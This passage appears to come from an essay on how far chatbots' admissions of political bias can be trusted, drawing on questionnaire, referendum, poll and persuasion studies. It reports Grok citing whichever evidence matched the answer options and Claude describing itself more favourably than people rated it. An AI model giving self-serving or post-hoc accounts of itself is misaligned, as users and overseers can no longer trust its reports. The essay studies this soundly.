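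They should also avoid stopping too soon. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a 32-billion-parameter model learned its characters' preferences well before it could report them. At one checkpoint, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Anyone who tested the model only at the earlier checkpoint would have concluded that it knew little about its own preferences.

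Finally, each of the four versions needs several training runs. In one experiment by Roe and colleagues, a trait grew over successive models when the first was trained on 24 examples, but faded to almost nothing when it was trained on 26. Thousands of replies from one trained copy would show precisely what statements that copy makes about its politics, but not whether another copy trained the same way would make the same ones.

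## What an admission of bias taken from commentary is worth

If a chatbot calls itself left-leaning only because its training data described other chatbots that way, the statement may still be well supported. The support is stronger the more closely the chatbot resembles the models that researchers have tested.

### Reasoning from similar models

Models give very similar answers to political questionnaires. Nearly all the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested landed in the same quadrant of the Political Compass. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models with 184 members of Switzerland's National Council on Smartvote, a Swiss policy questionnaire. The models clustered to the left of the council's average position, and neither the developer's country nor public access to the weights made a detectable difference. Leading models from different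 families agreed with each other more (92.3%) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%).

A chatbot might therefore describe itself best by relying on test results from other models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, other models' measured behaviour was a much better guide to how a model behaves than its own self-report. Blandfort and Pawar recommend consulting tests of a similar model when nobody can test the model itself. The same reasoning could apply to political lean.

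Suppose 90 of 100 chatbots lean left (an invented figure). If a chatbot has this figure and no information that sets it apart from the rest, it should put its own chance of leaning left at 90%, so "I probably lean left" is a sensible answer.

Now suppose we add the fact that the chatbot had intensive training in political balance. If 20% of the 90 left-leaning chatbots and 80% of the other 10 had this training, that is 18 and 8 chatbots. Of those 26, 18 lean left, so the chance that this chatbot leans left falls to 69%.

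The 90% figure could also be out of date. Suppose only 60 of 100 current chatbots lean left, and 12 of those and 32 of the other 40 had the training. A chatbot that had the training would then have a 12 in 44, or 27%, chance of leaning left. If it had read only the older studies, it would still say, wrongly, that it probably leans left.

A developer's stated aims are weaker evidence than this kind of training. If the developers of all 100 chatbots say they train for balance, the claim gives no information about how any one chatbot leans. Most of the models that chose "centrist" in the main Opper poll cited such aims.

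Published studies may also leave out the models that differ most from the rest. Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the Smartvote questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. Such a cutoff could easily exclude models trained to avoid taking sides. The age of the studies may matter less. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of earlier and later models, and six had moved one way and six the other, although a sample this small could easily miss a real trend.

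### Self-labels and test results

Opper also asked the same six models the question without a centrist option, and all six chose "left-leaning". In a third poll, Opper asked four models, *as a hypothetical, would you say you lean more left or right?* Three chose left, and Grok 4.20 chose right.

The Washington Post tested two of the same model versions, and Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives an even-handedness score for a third. Barmettler had leading models vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries.

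| Model | Self-label | Test result | Source of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Centrist, or left without that option | Both sides in 93% of answers, only the left in 7% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | Left (no centrist option) | Only the left in 80% of answers | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 | Centrist, or left without that option | Voted with the Swiss majority in 98% of referendums | Barmettler |
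| Claude Opus 4.6 | Left, with or without a centrist option | Votes closest to the Green Liberals, just left of the Centre party | Barmettler |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Left (no centrist option) | 95% for even-handedness | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.20 | Right (no centrist option) | Voted no in 94% of referendums | Barmettler |

Both of Gemini's labels fit the Post's result, though they seem to contradict each other. Gemini usually gave both sides, so "centrist" is the closest of three options. Its few one-sided answers all favoured the left, so "left" is closer than "right" when those are the only choices. But this doesn't show that the labels came from those answers, which Gemini didn't mention in any of the polls. It cited its training in neutrality when it called itself centrist, and "independent analyses of large language models" when it chose left in the two-option version of the main poll.

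The Post's test and the polls also asked for different things. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, says that the Post told the models not to write in the first person, while Opper asked them about themselves. The Post asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable, whereas each poll answer is a single reply. Google told the Post that it couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Gemini's willingness to answer also varied with the text it was given. In Barmettler's experiment, it refused to vote on 98% of the referendums when it saw a short German summary, but on only 13% when it saw the full text.

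Grok 4.1 Fast used commentary to support conflicting verdicts about its own politics. When it called itself centrist, it cited quizzes that supposedly placed it near the centre. When it had to choose a side, it cited studies that found a left lean and added that "self-reported neutrality doesn't override tested tendencies". The available options seem to have determined the verdict, and Grok then cited evidence to match.

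Published tests could also support calling Grok right-leaning. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found that Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right. The Post, however, found that a version of Grok more often gave only left-leaning arguments than only right-leaning ones. In the referendums, Grok 4.20 rejected 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones, which looks more like caution about change than a right-wing lean.

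Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to call itself left-leaning when "centrist" was an option. It was also the only one of eight models whose referendum votes came closest to the Green Liberals, while five were closest to the Centre party. The match could easily be a coincidence rather than a sign of self-knowledge, because GPT-5.4 is the only other version with both a main-poll answer and referendum votes that Barmettler could analyse.

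Barmettler's main finding casts doubt on any single label for a model's politics. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with centrist ones in the referendums, and a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted (a correlation of −0.25 across eight models). One possible reason is that left-wing parties more often back change. A model that is less likely to support change when given a concrete proposal would vote with them less, even if its left-right position stayed the same. "Left-leaning" and "centrist" could then both be accurate descriptions of the same model.

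A label taken from commentary can also reflect faults in the test behind it. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' scores on the Political Compass's libertarian–authoritarian axis were almost unrelated to their scores on another quiz's authority scale (0.03), but strongly related to cultural progressivism (0.72). When Claude repeats that models are "left-libertarian", the accurate part may be that they are culturally progressive. A score near the centre can also mislead. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a test that reorders the answer options, so a model whose answers don't depend on the questions scores near the centre.

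### Saying where the claim comes from

If a model writes "Studies of models like me find a left lean," the user can see where the claim comes from. "I notice that I lean left" implies that the model observed the lean itself, which it may never have done. A user who already knew about the studies would learn nothing from the first statement, but might take the second as independent confirmation.

Claude Opus 4.7 was fairly clear about its sources in the hypothetical poll, where it cited studies of models "similar to me". Claude Opus 4.6's answer to the two-option version of the main poll was less clear because it relied on "external research and observable tendencies" but didn't identify who had observed the tendencies.

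A model asked "Do you lean left?" can answer directly and still give its source: "I probably do, a little. Most chatbots did in published tests, though I haven't checked my own answers." Listing studies about other chatbots can be a way of avoiding the question. If Gemini could look up the Post's test, it should mention that its own version usually gave both sides.

A model could also make "I notice" true by answering twenty policy questions, rereading its answers and counting how many favoured each side. The sample would be small, and the model might judge it badly, but the user could check the count.

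An answer that sounds candid isn't necessarily more accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their conversational style with people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as the least guarded of nine leading models, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Its admission of a political lean may likewise be part of how it presents itself. But models tend to describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI in general, so "most chatbots lean left" may be less distorted than a model's claim about itself.

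### What users do with a warning

The worth of an admission also depends on how people react to it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings about ChatGPT's bias in a preregistered experiment with 2,144 people in the United States. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, which was instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade the participant of the economists' view over three exchanges.

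Before the conversation, one group saw no warning and a second read that AI systems in general can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The fourth read the third group's warning and also saw facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the warning about training data and by 0.86 when the warning also mentioned Altman, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The general warning had no detectable effect. With the strongest warning, 22.1% of participants dropped the belief entirely, compared with 34.4% without a warning. Participants given the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more than those without one, so they hadn't simply stopped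 paying attention.

The warning about training data closely resembles Claude's explanation in the main Opper poll. Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a large amount of left-leaning media and academic text, and that this might affect its answers. A chatbot's own admission could plausibly make conservative users more resistant in the same way.

But the researchers wrote the warnings, and participants read them before ChatGPT said anything. A chatbot that admits a fault might instead seem more honest and gain some trust. Each directional warning also described a bias against the participant's own side, so Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right. The experiment therefore can't show how a Democrat would react to a chatbot that says it leans left.

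The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, but it was arguing for views that economists widely accept, so they left more people with mistaken beliefs. If a chatbot were arguing one side of an open moral question, the same resistance could protect users from its bias. An admission like "I lean left" doesn't help users tell these cases apart, and if the chatbot is balanced, the admission gives them a false reason to distrust it.

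An admission would be more useful if it named the subjects on which the model leans. Barmettler cites earlier research that found models leaning left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. A user who knew this could check an answer about pollution for a left-wing slant and an answer about prisons for a right-wing one.

### When admissions become commentary

A chatbot's admission can also become part of the public commentary that later chatbots learn from. For example, a model can repeat the claim that chatbots lean left when describing itself. If a website publishes that answer, a later model may encounter it in its training data or through a web search. If ten chatbots repeat one study's finding, the later model may encounter eleven statements that chatbots lean left, all based on the same study.

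Chatbots' statements about political bias are already published on web pages that anyone collecting text for a new model could include. In Opper's *Are ai models politically left biased?*, seven of ten models answered yes, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro supported its answer with studies from Stanford, MIT and Yale. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, Sonar Pro named Claude as the most politically biased of six chatbots, partly because studies had found it to be liberal. Neither page is evidence that a later model learned from it.

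A complete loop occurred through live search when Grok 4 looked up its surname and found the meme about its earlier "MechaHitler" remark. That case didn't involve a self-assessment of political lean. The evidence on training is less direct, but in experiments by Roe and colleagues, traits usually persisted or faded when each new model learned from its predecessor's output.

A loop could also spread claims of neutrality, since Opper published five "centrist" answers alongside Claude's admission in the main poll. In either case, it would help if chatbots named the study behind a claim, its date and the model versions it tested. People who compile training data could then trace many repeated claims back to one source. A statement like "I notice that I lean left" names no source, so each new quotation of it could look like fresh evidence.
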